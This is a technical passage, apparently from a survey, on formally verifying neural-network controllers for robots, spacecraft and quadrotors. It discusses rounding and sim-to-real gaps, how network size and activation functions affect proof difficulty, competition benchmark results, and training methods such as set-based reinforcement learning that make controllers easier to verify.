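If values above 0.6 are unsafe, the overlap with the unsafe region disappears with 16 pieces, which shows that the earlier bounds were too loose and the controller is safe. If values above 0.45 are unsafe, the upper limit never falls to 0.45, and with 64 pieces the set computed for the topmost piece lies entirely above it, which proves a violation. The upper limit's excess over 0.5 halves with each round of splitting, so the likely answer is visible after a few rounds. In a real closed loop, the error shrinks less regularly, so extrapolating from the first few rounds can only suggest whether further splitting is worthwhile.

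For the docking spacecraft, the obvious starting point is the corner of the initial set where the margin is 0.007 metres per second. If a verification tool fails even on a tiny box around that corner, the search in step 2 has a precise target. If it succeeds, the corner is not the obstacle, and the remaining work is to find which larger boxes fail and when.

### When a valid proof does not carry over

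The opposite disagreement is more dangerous, because a controller with a valid proof can fail on the real machine. The proof applies to a sensor model, equations of motion and a network computed in exact arithmetic, and the real machine can differ from each. The racing car's missing laser readings were one such difference.

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that in double precision with downward rounding, computing $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. A parallel processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the output computed by the device running it. Using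 more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't fix this if the device still rounds.

Their experiments use networks designed to exploit such differences, so they are not evidence that ordinary controllers often go wrong this way. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most about $6\times10^{-8}$, so when a neuron adds 64 terms, the error is at most about $4\times10^{-6}$ of the sum of their absolute values. Later layers can amplify this error, but in a small controller it is usually far below the sensor error. It matters most when two actions have almost equal scores or the proof has no margin. In half precision, the bound for 64 terms rises to about 3%. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) notes that implementations sometimes use extremely low precision for speed, and that the error becomes infinite if a number grows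 too large for the format.

A proof can allow for rounding by adding an error bound to the network's output before passing it to the plant. Another option is to use a controller without floating-point arithmetic. The cell-based controllers for Car2D and docking are digital circuits, so the tool checks the same function that the hardware computes.

Developers may also change the network after the proof. They often remove connections or store the weights with fewer digits to fit the controller onto a small chip. Cao and colleagues warn that such compression invalidates guarantees established for the original network, so they search for small networks from the start. Their networks need between 0.5 and 7.5 kilobytes of memory and run on a microcontroller without compression.

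Cao and colleagues model errors in the controller's sensor readings by multiplying each reading by $1+w$, where $w$ is a new random number with a standard deviation of 5% at every step. They report that their controllers transferred safely from simulation to a real cart and pole and a real quadrotor. But the modelled noise shrinks to zero as the reading does, and it varies randomly from step to step, so the guarantee does not cover a constant error, such as a position sensor that always reads one centimetre too high.

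The equations of motion may be wrong as well. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a controller designed with an accurate model tolerates small mismatches, while one designed with a poor model performs well in simulation and fails in physical experiments. A proof based on the poor model could be correct but useless for the physical machine.

One remedy is to measure how wrong the model can be. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator. They train it on finite data but formally guarantee that the bound holds over the whole state space. They demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot and a pendulum. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with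 random behaviour, where the guarantee is probabilistic. Both guarantees cover only the gap between the simple model and the detailed simulator, which may itself differ from the real machine.

A proof can include such bounds directly. In the one-dimensional example, let the sensor error be at most $e$ and the error in the plant's next state at most $\gamma$. The half-width of the reachable set then follows

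$$r_{k+1}=0.5\,r_k+0.5\,e+\gamma ,$$

which settles at $e+2\gamma$ instead of shrinking to zero. With $e=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.03$, the state is certain to end up within about 0.08 of the target, but a proof that it comes closer is no longer possible.

The competition's benchmarks include almost none of these errors. None of the 12 adds sensor noise, and only one, a simple vehicle, adds an unknown disturbance (at most 0.0001) to the equations of motion. Allowing for larger errors would make the proofs more relevant to real machines, but it would also widen the computed sets and could make some specifications false. For example, if an unmodelled push added 0.008 metres per second to the docking spacecraft's speed in the worst starting state, the spacecraft would break the speed limit unless the controller braked in time.

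## Network and task properties that make proof harder

A larger network or a longer horizon can lower the share of proved controllers by causing more real violations or by making proofs harder to find. Few studies measure both effects.

### Larger networks

Corsi and colleagues compared networks of four sizes in their grid world and robot navigation tasks. They averaged the violation rate over the four best-performing networks of each size.

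| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Grid world | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.69 ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 2.14 ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 2.52 ± 1.58 |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 4.59 ± 0.73 |

The average rises with size in both tasks. If the spreads are standard deviations, which the paper doesn't state, the gap between the smallest and largest networks is unlikely to be due to chance. Neighbouring sizes are much harder to distinguish. In navigation, the average for 4 × 128 networks is 0.45 higher than for 2 × 32 networks, less than half the spread among networks of either size. In the grid world, the paper reports a rate of 0.09 for the 2 × 32 ReLU design in this comparison but 0.05 in another, and that difference is larger than the one between the two smallest sizes.

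Part of the increase could come from how the rate is measured. ProVe, the tool that produced these figures, can overstate the rate by counting undecided pieces as violations, and looser bounds could leave more pieces undecided in larger networks. Corsi and colleagues do not report how much of each rate comes from undecided pieces.

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil et al., 2026) reports violations and unknown verdicts separately. Its framework, diffRL, gives two copies of the same controller slightly different inputs and checks whether their actions differ too much. One of the controllers, Pensieve, chooses among six bitrates for streaming video. The chosen bitrate must not fall by three or more levels when the measured network throughput rises by up to 0.01 and all other inputs stay fixed. Six pairs of bitrates would break this rule,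 so diffRL sends the solvers six queries, each with a ten-minute limit.

One version of Pensieve had 64 neurons per layer and about 27,000 parameters, and another had 128 neurons per layer and about 103,000 parameters. Both earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one produced about 45% fewer unknown verdicts, which makes it easier to analyse, though not necessarily safer.

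In another case study, adding a layer to CMARS, a controller that shares out radio capacity in a mobile network, increased both violations and unknown verdicts. Its networks have two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons and choose among 15 or 30 allocation levels. The table gives the results from Gurobi, the general-purpose optimiser, for the rule that a change of up to 0.01 in each input must not shift the allocation by more than about half the scale.

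| Hidden layers | Allocation levels | Queries | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 56 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| 2 | 30 | 210 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 210 | 189 | 4 | 17 |

For the three-layer network with 15 levels, Marabou found 41 violations, so many of the cases Gurobi reported as unknown were real failures. Only one network was tested per design, and another seed could have changed the results.

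The number of unknown verdicts also depends on the solver. Of the queries that Gurobi or α,β-CROWN settled, about 60% were settled by only one of the two solvers for the larger Pensieve network, compared with about 35% for the smaller one. Gurobi was the most reliable solver on the two-layer CMARS networks, but it found fewer violations than Marabou on the three-layer network with 15 levels.

Larger networks make closed-loop proofs harder too. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, trained small and large networks with DDPG for six control tasks and analysed them with the reachability tool POLAR. It verified all 12 small networks but only eight of the 12 large ones, and did not finish on the other four. Where it verified both versions, the large network took 1.8 to 7.4 times as long.

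The racing-car study is an exception, because Verisig spent less time on the larger networks. In their 2019 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues list the time it spent on the network itself for each piece of the starting strip. This averaged 553, 853 and 724 seconds for the three TD3 controllers with 64 neurons per layer and 21 laser rays, but only 197 and 355 seconds for the two proved controllers with 128 neurons per layer. The larger networks also led to fewer combinations of walls that the rays could hit, but they took less time even per combination. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

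### Steep responses and switching neurons

The weights determine how much error each neuron adds to the computed bounds. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum ranges from $\ell<0$ to $u>0$, the neuron can switch between inactive and active. Its upper bounding line is then furthest from the true function at zero, where the gap is

$$\frac{-u\,\ell}{u-\ell}.$$

For a range from $-r$ to $r$, this is $r/2$.

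Changing one constant in a network can affect how tightly its output can be bounded, even when its size and weights stay the same. For example, if a network has one neuron and an input $x$ between −1 and 1, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is always active, so its linear bounds are exact. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ switches at zero, so its linear upper bound can be 0.5 too high.

An exact solver needs to split cases only for neurons that can switch between active and inactive within the input range. A network with 500 neurons, 20 of which can switch, may therefore be easier to verify than one with 100 neurons that can all switch. Widening the input range usually increases the number of neurons that can switch.

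Larger weights widen the ranges of values that reach later layers. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight makes the sums four times as large in the second layer and 64 times as large in the sixth. The gaps for switching neurons grow in proportion.

A smooth controller can have the same problem. On inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, a straight line approximates $\tanh(x)$ to within about 0.00013. For the ten times steeper function $\tanh(10x)$, the corresponding line has an error of about 0.082, more than 600 times as large. Splitting the input range into small pieces reduces this error, but the steeper function needs more pieces.

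These errors compound in a closed loop. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) shows this with POLAR on a plant with two state variables. Between the third and fourth control steps, the error interval for the network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the interval for the plant's motion grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Simulated trajectories stayed close together.

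Steepness can also cause real violations. Zangooei and colleagues found an input for which a change of at most 0.001 raised a CMARS controller's allocation from 3 units to 29. Tighter bounds would not remove this violation, because the network actually responds this way. Training that flattens a controller's response could therefore reduce both violations and unknown verdicts.

### Activation functions

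Corsi and colleagues also compared activation functions, averaging each one's violation rate over its five best-performing seeds. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

| Activation | Grid world | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 1.85 ± 0.54 |
| Tanh | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 1.05 ± 0.98 |
| Swish | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 2.84 ± 0.13 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 1.66 ± 0.24 |

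Tanh has the highest rate in the grid world and the lowest in navigation, and swish has the reverse. The activation may matter within one task, but these results don't support choosing one in general. Corsi and colleagues also tried the sigmoid, an S-shaped function like tanh with values between 0 and 1, but none of those networks reached the required success rate.

The activation function has a clearer effect on proof effort, though the effect depends on the tool. In the POLAR experiments, ReLU networks took less time than tanh networks of the same size in all nine cases where both proofs succeeded. The success rate was the same, as proofs failed for two of the 12 networks with each activation. Verisig 2.0 cannot analyse ReLU networks.

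Different activations sometimes require different verification tools, which makes comparisons unreliable. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) trained barrier functions of the same size with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and found that they differed most at the verification stage. But the paper used its own method for the ReLU networks and two general-purpose solvers for the others, so the difference could come from the tools. The comparison also covers certificates rather than controllers.

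### The same design with different weights

The two navigation controllers in the 2026 competition have the same layers, plant, initial set and specification, and differ only in how they were trained. Both are safe on this specification, but the standard controller was harder to prove safe. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the other, and CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces and 25 pieces, respectively.

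Tian and colleagues also observed that networks trained for the same task can have significantly different verification results even when only their weights differ. In their 2022 paper, they started training from smaller weights because Verisig 2.0 otherwise produced larger errors.

Corsi and colleagues took the inputs on which their five best grid-world controllers violated the rules and mapped them by the robot's position. The controllers differed only in their random seeds, but their violations were concentrated in different parts of the grid. The rules concern only nearby obstacles and the chosen move, so the robot's position should make no difference. But the networks receive the position as an input, and each learned to react to it differently.

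The violating regions also move during training. Corsi and colleagues mapped one controller at four points near the end of its training, dividing the grid into 64 cells. The table shows two of these cells and the average over all 64.

| Training update | Cell near the lower left corner | Cell near the upper right corner | Average of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 0.069 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.017 |

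The average hardly changed, but the worst cell moved from one side of the grid to the other. A developer who tested only the region that was worst at update 440 would have seen a large improvement and missed the new problem. Corsi and colleagues warn that repairing one region during training may create violations elsewhere.

Zangooei and colleagues followed Pensieve from its random starting weights to 150,000 training steps. The larger network had more violations early in training and more proofs later. Some queries that the solvers had proved became violations after further training, so a proof for one saved version does not apply to the next.

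The share of unknown verdicts also varied between saved versions of the network, although its size and the input range stayed the same. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that later versions can have more complicated boundaries between actions even when they obey the rules better. If so, training would make the property true more often but also harder to prove.

### Control steps and initial sets

The task can make a proof difficult even if the network is small, partly because the wrapping effect can build up with every control step. *OVERT* (2021) reduces this effect by keeping formulas that span several steps.

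More frequent decisions can therefore make a proof harder over the same physical time. Suppose the closed loop halves the distance between trajectories every second, and the tool adds a fixed error $c$ at every control step, for example by converting one kind of set into another. With control period $\tau$, the half-width of the computed set follows

$$r_{k+1}=0.5^{\tau}r_k+c,\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad \frac{c}{1-0.5^{\tau}} .$$

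For $\tau=0.2$ seconds this is about $7.7c$, and for $\tau=0.02$ it is about $73c$. By contrast, if the action range is too wide by $g$ on each side, each step adds only about $g\tau$, and the total settles near $1.5g$ for both periods. Frequent control steps are therefore most harmful to tools that lose precision each time they pass results between the network and the plant.

Widening the initial set also makes a proof harder, and it can make the specification false by adding states from which the controller fails. The same applies to widening the input range when checking a single decision. Zangooei and colleagues tested Aurora, a controller that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over a network. Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN all proved three properties on the middle 70% of each input's range. On the full range, Marabou and α,β-CROWN returned "unknown", while Gurobi found a violation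 of each property.

### State variables, sensor inputs and specifications

Aurora has nine inputs, so a region spanning 70% of each input's range covers $0.7^9$, or about 4%, of the total input volume. With more inputs, the same percentage of each range covers even less of the volume. Closed-loop proofs for controllers with sensor inputs also need a model of the sensor readings, which limited the racing-car proofs to about 40 laser rays.

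Some controllers, such as Pensieve and Aurora, receive a history of recent measurements. As with the Turtlebot's laser beams, letting every measurement vary independently can produce counterexamples that never occur in operation. Zangooei and colleagues recommend excluding such cases by narrowing the range of inputs.

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, but only the six whose initial values span a range need splitting. CROWN-Reach cut three of these ranges into eight parts and one into two to get its 1,024 pieces. Cutting all six into eight parts would have made 262,144 pieces.

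A proof is also harder when the specification leaves little margin, and the margin can depend on timing. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, the vehicle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so JuliaReach had to check the reachable set it computed at exactly ten seconds instead of over the whole last time interval.

For controllers with discrete actions, the specification can also multiply the number of queries. CMARS has 28 forbidden pairs with 15 allocation levels and a rule that limits changes in one direction, and 105 with 30 levels and a similar rule.

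### CartPole, navigation and the quadrotor

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that CartPole is hard to verify because its controller acts so often. It makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. From the eighth second onwards, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within ±0.001 of zero. The table compares this with the standard navigation controller and the quadrotor.

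| | Navigation | Quadrotor | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Variables that start in a range | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Control period | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s |
| Control steps | 30 | 50 | 500 |
| Starting width of the position or altitude | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Width allowed at the end | 1 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| CORA's result | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 227 s with each starting range cut to 40% |

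CartPole differs from the other tasks both in its number of steps and in how much its range of states must shrink to fit inside the goal. The navigation robot's range of positions can grow to five times its initial width and still fit. The quadrotor's range of altitudes has to shrink to 15% of its initial width, and the cart's range of positions has to shrink to 1%, or to 2.5% with the smaller initial set.

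The upright pole is also unstable. Under the benchmark's equations, a small tilt grows more than a hundredfold within a second if the controller does nothing. The controller prevents this by reacting to each tilt, but if a tool doesn't track how the controller's action depends on the tilt, the set of possible states it computes grows almost as if the pole were uncontrolled. In navigation, an error in position persists but doesn't grow on its own.

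The analysis can fail even over a short horizon. When Tian and colleagues tried another version of CartPole with a different controller, both POLAR and Verisig 2.0 stopped after 20 steps because their errors had become too large.

The number of state variables does not explain the results either. CORA verified the quadrotor controller in less than a tenth of the time it needed for the standard navigation controller, even though the quadrotor task has three times as many state variables and more control steps. The plants, networks, initial sets and specifications all differ between the three tasks, so the competition cannot show how much any one factor contributes to the difficulty of proof.

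CartPole may have been hard to verify partly because its controller actually misses the target from some starting states, which shrinking the initial set may have removed.

### An experiment that could separate the factors

A better experiment would start with one trained controller that a tool can prove and change one factor at a time. Some changes make the analysis larger without affecting what the controller does:

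- To test network size, duplicate every hidden neuron and halve the weights that leave each copy. The network has twice as many neurons but computes the same function. Any extra proof effort comes from size alone, while networks trained at the larger size would show the additional effect of what they learn.
- To test the number of state variables, analyse two separate copies of the robot and its controller as one system. The navigation task would then have eight state variables, and the specification would be true for the pair exactly when it is true for the single robot.
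- To test how much precision the specification requires, compute the reachable set once and compare it with goal regions of different sizes.

Other changes affect the system's actual behaviour. A wider initial set may include a state that leads to a violation, and a shorter control period changes the trajectories, so each of these variants needs its own search for violations before the proof attempt. The tool, its settings and the time limit should stay fixed, and the results should report the verdicts, the number of pieces and the running time.

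The experiment would then have to be repeated with many seeds. If the spreads reported by Corsi and colleagues are typical, an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.45 between their two smallest navigation designs would require about 110 networks of each size, rather than the four they had.

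## Training controllers to be easier to verify

Developers usually train a controller first and try to verify it afterwards. Some methods add computed bounds to the training objective, so that a later proof is more likely to succeed. Training a controller together with a certificate, as for the docking spacecraft, has the same aim but prepares the controller for one particular proof.

Easier verification does not always mean safer behaviour. On inputs between −1 and 1, the two networks

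$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-1$$

both compute $y=x$. A tool that uses zonotopes replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $0.5x+0.25\pm0.25$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $-0.5x+0.25\pm0.25$. For the network on the left it therefore computes $x\pm0.5$, a range of $[-1.5,1.5]$. The neuron in the network on the right is always active, so the tool finds the exact range $[-1,1]$. Training that turned the left network into the right one would help a proof without changing a single action. Training could also narrow the range by weakening the response to $y=0.5x$. That changes what the controller does, and it depends on the plant whether the change is safer.

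### Set-based reinforcement learning

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on DDPG and its two networks, the actor and the critic. Ordinary DDPG passes single states through both networks, whereas the set-based version passes whole sets of states. Training repeats five steps:

1. Surround the current state with a box that contains every reading within a sensor error of $\epsilon$ per variable.
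2. Pass the box through the actor as a zonotope. The result $A$ contains every action that the controller could choose from those readings. The simulator carries out only the action at the centre of $A$, plus exploration noise.
3. Pass the states and actions through the critic together, which gives a range $Q$ of estimated returns.
4. Update the critic to reduce the loss

$$\tfrac12\,(c_Q-y)^2+\frac{\eta_Q}{\epsilon}\,\ln w(Q),$$

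where $c_Q$ is the centre of $Q$, $w(Q)$ is its width and $y$ is the usual DDPG target.

5. Update the actor to increase

$$c_Q-\frac{\eta_\mu}{\epsilon}\Big[\omega\ln w(A)+(1-\omega)\ln w(Q)\Big].$$

The terms with $c_Q$ are ordinary DDPG, and the logarithms penalise wide sets. If there are several actions, $\ln w(A)$ is the sum of the logarithms of their widths. Because of the logarithm, halving a width reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the set is wide or narrow. The parameter $\omega$ determines which width is penalised. With $\omega=1$, only the width of the action set is penalised, so the critic can work with single points, which saves computation.

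For a linear controller $u=-g\,x$ with sensor error at most $\epsilon$, the action set has width $2g\epsilon$, so the penalty pushes the gain $g$ down. In the plant $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, a gain of 1 reaches the target in one step, while a gain of 0.5 halves the distance at each step. A gain of zero gives a set of zero width, but the state never moves. The logarithm of the width falls without limit as $g$ approaches zero, so the penalty can outweigh the reward if its weight is too large. Wendl and colleagues found that very large weights slow learning or prevent convergence.

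A weaker response can also make the system less precise. With the sensor error $e=0.02$ and the plant error $\gamma=0.03$ from the earlier example, the half-width of the reachable set settles at $e+\gamma/g$ for gains between 0 and 1. Lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore widens the set from ±0.08 to ±0.14. At the lower gain, the controller reacts less to sensor errors but corrects disturbances more slowly.

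### Results against ordinary and adversarial training

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, the navigation task and two simplified quadrotors, with five seeds per method and a sensor error of 0.1 during training. They measured a guaranteed lower limit on the return. They calculated the limit from reachable sets, which CORA computes with a new sensor error at every step, by treating the robot as always being at the point of the set farthest from its target. A low limit can therefore result from poor behaviour or loose bounds.

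The set-trained controllers could tolerate sensor errors up to nine times larger than the others could before verification failed. The comparison included ordinary DDPG and several forms of adversarial training, which search the box of possible readings for a single bad one and train on that. Controllers trained against an attack resisted it better than ordinary DDPG controllers, but their guaranteed return was no better. Adversarial training uses one point of the box at a time, so it does not directly shrink the bound over the whole box.

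Tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, provide further evidence that the method changes behaviour. No verification tool can compute Hopper's reachable sets, so Wendl and colleagues compared controllers by their worst returns in 200 runs with random sensor noise and 50 runs under attack. The set-trained controllers did better in both tests. Tighter bounds can't explain this improvement, because the tests don't use bounds.

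When sensor errors are small or absent, the version that penalises only the action set can receive less reward than ordinary DDPG. The quadrotor that flies straight up and down, for instance, moves more slowly and reaches its target altitude later. Setting $\omega$ below 1 recovers some of the reward while keeping much of the robustness.

Training also takes longer. On three of the small tasks, the version with $\omega=1$ took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary DDPG, and the version that also passes sets through the critic took 4.2 to 5.3 times as long. On Hopper, even the $\omega=1$ version took 7.7 times as long.

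After set-based training, a tool still has to verify the finished controller, and the proof covers only the assumed equations of motion and sensor errors.

### Two navigation controllers

The clearest comparison is between the two navigation controllers in the 2026 competition, which differ only in their training. They have the same specification and the same design, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The table gives the results from Sasaki and colleagues.

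| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 411.6 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 134.9 s with 640 pieces | Proved in 22.5 s with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | Proved in 32.6 s with 225 pieces, for a continuously varying action |

CORA is about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller than on the ordinary one, and CROWN-Reach is six times faster. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting square into pieces of 0.005 by 0.0125 for the ordinary controller, while pieces of 0.04 by 0.04, about 26 times the area, were enough for the set-trained one. CORA might have had an advantage, because some of its developers helped to develop the training method and both use zonotopes. JuliaReach may have had one too, because it also analyses the network with zonotopes. But CROWN-Reach also benefits,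 and it uses linear bounds instead.

Both controllers satisfy the specification, so the benefit of set-based training here was in verification. The proof took less computation, and JuliaReach could complete it only for the set-trained controller. This benchmark has no sensor noise, however. Wendl and colleagues show that small sensor errors can steer an ordinarily trained navigation controller into the obstacle, while CORA verifies a set-trained one despite such errors. Set-based training can therefore also make a controller's behaviour safer when its sensors are noisy.

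These results still come from only one pair of networks. Wendl and colleagues report almost the same times, such as 423 and 2.0 seconds with CORA, so they probably tested the same two networks, although their paper describes hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The paper also reports that a fifth tool, NNV, verified the set-trained controller in 32 minutes but could not verify the other.

If the training method made no difference, the set-trained network would still be easier to verify in half of all such pairs. The 180-fold gap makes chance a less plausible explanation, but nobody has measured how much CORA's time varies between seeds on this task. Training four networks of each kind would be a much better test, because all four set-trained networks would be easier to verify than all four ordinary ones by chance only 1 time in 70.

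### Extending the proved horizon step by step

A width penalty treats all directions alike, even when the robot is nowhere near an obstacle. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, penalise computed sets only when they overlap the unsafe region. If an obstacle covers the interval $[a,b]$ and the computed set is $[\ell,h]$, the penalty is

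$$\max(h-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-\ell,\,0).$$

For an obstacle at $[1,2]$ and a computed set $[0.4,1.3]$, the penalty is $(1.3-1)\times(2-0.4)=0.48$. It falls to zero once the set's upper limit drops to 1. Training can lower the penalty by steering the robot away from the obstacle or by tightening the bounds.

Training follows a curriculum of increasingly difficult stages. It starts with a controller from an existing safe reinforcement learning method and divides the initial set into cells. In stage $k$, α,β-CROWN bounds the states reachable from each cell after $k$ steps. Training with the penalty continues until none of the bounded sets overlaps the unsafe region or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and then stage $k+1$ begins. Starting with a long horizon would be harder because the bounds loosen with every step.

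Because later training can undo earlier success, the method stores cells that came close to the unsafe region in earlier stages and keeps them in the penalty.

Following 20 steps in one computation takes a lot of memory and time. Wu and colleagues instead compute a box after some of the steps and start the next computation from that box. This reduced the time for 20 rounds of training on one cell in a lane-following task from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds. Each box discards links between variables, but training also makes the boxes tighter.

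Some cells may remain unproved at the end. The method groups these by the kind of violation, trains a separate copy of the controller for each group and repeats this until every cell has a proof. The robot then selects its controller based on where it starts. With a single controller, the proof covered 97.6% and 96.9% of the initial set in two planar quadrotor tasks and 74.7% in a three-dimensional quadrotor task.

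The table compares the method with five safe reinforcement learning methods that do not use verification during training. A horizon counts only if the proof covers the entire initial set.

| Task | Steps proved | Most steps for another method | Average reward | Highest reward for another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
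| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The reward falls by 44% in lane following and by 16% in the three-dimensional quadrotor task, although the quadrotor spreads overlap. In the other three tasks, the reward stays within 3% of the best competing method's.

The longer horizons come partly from safer behaviour. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states per task, and every competing controller had some real violations. In lane following, RESPO's controller was proved safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the initial set, but for only seven steps from the whole set. Some of its sampled runs left the safe region within 80 steps, so no tool could have proved the full specification. The new method had no violations in any task, even over 500 steps. By the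 $3/N$ rule, this limits its failure probability to about three in ten million for starting states drawn the same way.

The proved horizons are short in real time. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds for both kinds of quadrotor, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. The remaining nine or more seconds of each ten-second run were tested only in simulation.

The guarantee also covers a learned model instead of the plant. A small ReLU network, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, replaces the equations of motion so that α,β-CROWN can analyse the whole loop as one network. Wu and colleagues do not bound the difference between this model and the original equations. If the model's position were off by 0.001 in the same direction at every step, the error after 50 steps would be 0.05, half the width of one of the moving obstacles. A proof for the original equations would need a bound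 on this error at every step.

### Training without a reward

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, leave out the reward altogether. In each round of training, bound propagation computes a box of possible states for every step up to the horizon. The training loss depends only on these boxes. It pulls their centres towards the goal, penalises overlap with obstacles and penalises their total volume,

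$$\sum_t\prod_i(\overline{x}_{t,i}-\underline{x}_{t,i}),$$

where $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ and $\overline{x}_{t,i}$ are the computed limits of variable $i$ at step $t$. "Relaxed" means that the verifier is fast but inexact. The aim is a controller for which even such a verifier gives useful bounds, so that a robot could repeat the check while it is running.

In one test, a simple vehicle had to pass two obstacles and reach a goal in 24 steps. A linear controller avoided the obstacles in all sampled runs, but the computed boxes still overlapped one obstacle. For a network with three hidden layers, the boxes stayed clear of both obstacles, which proves the vehicle avoids them at every step.

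In another experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for the same task, with weights of 4 and 0.05 on the volume term. The sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. The larger weight seems to have made the controller easier to verify without making it safer, much like replacing the left network with the right one in the opening example. The comparison was visual and covered only one controller per weight, so it doesn't show how reliably this happens.

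The volume term can be small even for a long, thin box. A 10 by 0.001 box gets the same penalty as a 0.1 by 0.1 box, so the penalty doesn't help much if the long side points towards an obstacle.

A further term penalises changes in the box from one step to the next, which encourages a forward invariant set. In one run, the box at step 23 fitted inside the box at step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step 22 box. That box extends from about 8.4 to 13.9 in one direction, while the goal extends from 11.5 to 12.5. The vehicle therefore stays near the goal and away from the obstacles forever, but the proof doesn't show that it stays inside the goal.

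These guarantees apply to systems with known equations, including a simplified quadrotor model that has six state variables and omits rotation. They do not cover the motion between time steps. In the 24-step task, the vehicle moves on average at least 0.38 units per step past obstacles 1 unit wide, so it could pass through the corner of an obstacle between two safe positions. The paper demonstrates individual controllers and does not report a success rate across random seeds.

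### Limiting the worst runs and checking afterwards

Training can also target behaviour alone and leave verification until the end. This is the approach of He and colleagues, whose method for the simulated Turtlebot limits the average number of steps spent within half a metre of an obstacle in the worst tenth of runs. If nine runs have no such steps and the tenth has 30, the average over all ten is 3, which is within the limit of 10 used in training. But the average over the worst tenth is 30, so the controller would exceed the same limit applied to that tenth.

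A second critic estimates this tail by predicting the distribution of the remaining cost instead of its mean. The controller also receives a cost budget as an extra input, and this budget falls whenever the robot gets too close to an obstacle. During training, a multiplier raises the penalty when costs are too high. He and colleagues adjust the penalty using the 90th percentile plus the average cost, because the critic's estimate of the tail is less reliable on experience from older controllers.

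The method made behaviour safer in simulated tests, crashing in 1.7% of runs compared with 15% for plain TD3. It is less clear that limiting the worst runs makes a controller easier to verify. Two other methods, WCSAC and CVaR-CPO, also target the worst runs, but only 95.6% and 94.1% of their visited states passed the safety check, compared with 98.4% for plain TD3. He and colleagues report the width of the computed action ranges only for their own method, about 0.019 metres per second for speed and 0.087 radians per second for turning. Without widths for the other methods, it is unclear whether a high score comes from tighter bounds or from staying farther away from obstacles.

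They also limited the hidden layers to 26 neurons so that POLAR could compute the action ranges, which took about 2.5 seconds per state. All seven methods used this size, so the limit made verification easier for all of them.

In 500 trials with a real wheeled robot, the collision rate rose to 8%, but the share of states that passed the check was almost the same as in simulation (99.2% compared with 99.1%). The check therefore did not detect the loss of safety. Its guarantee covers only the network's actions, not the robot's motion, whether in the real plant or in a model.

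### Networks that are easier to bound

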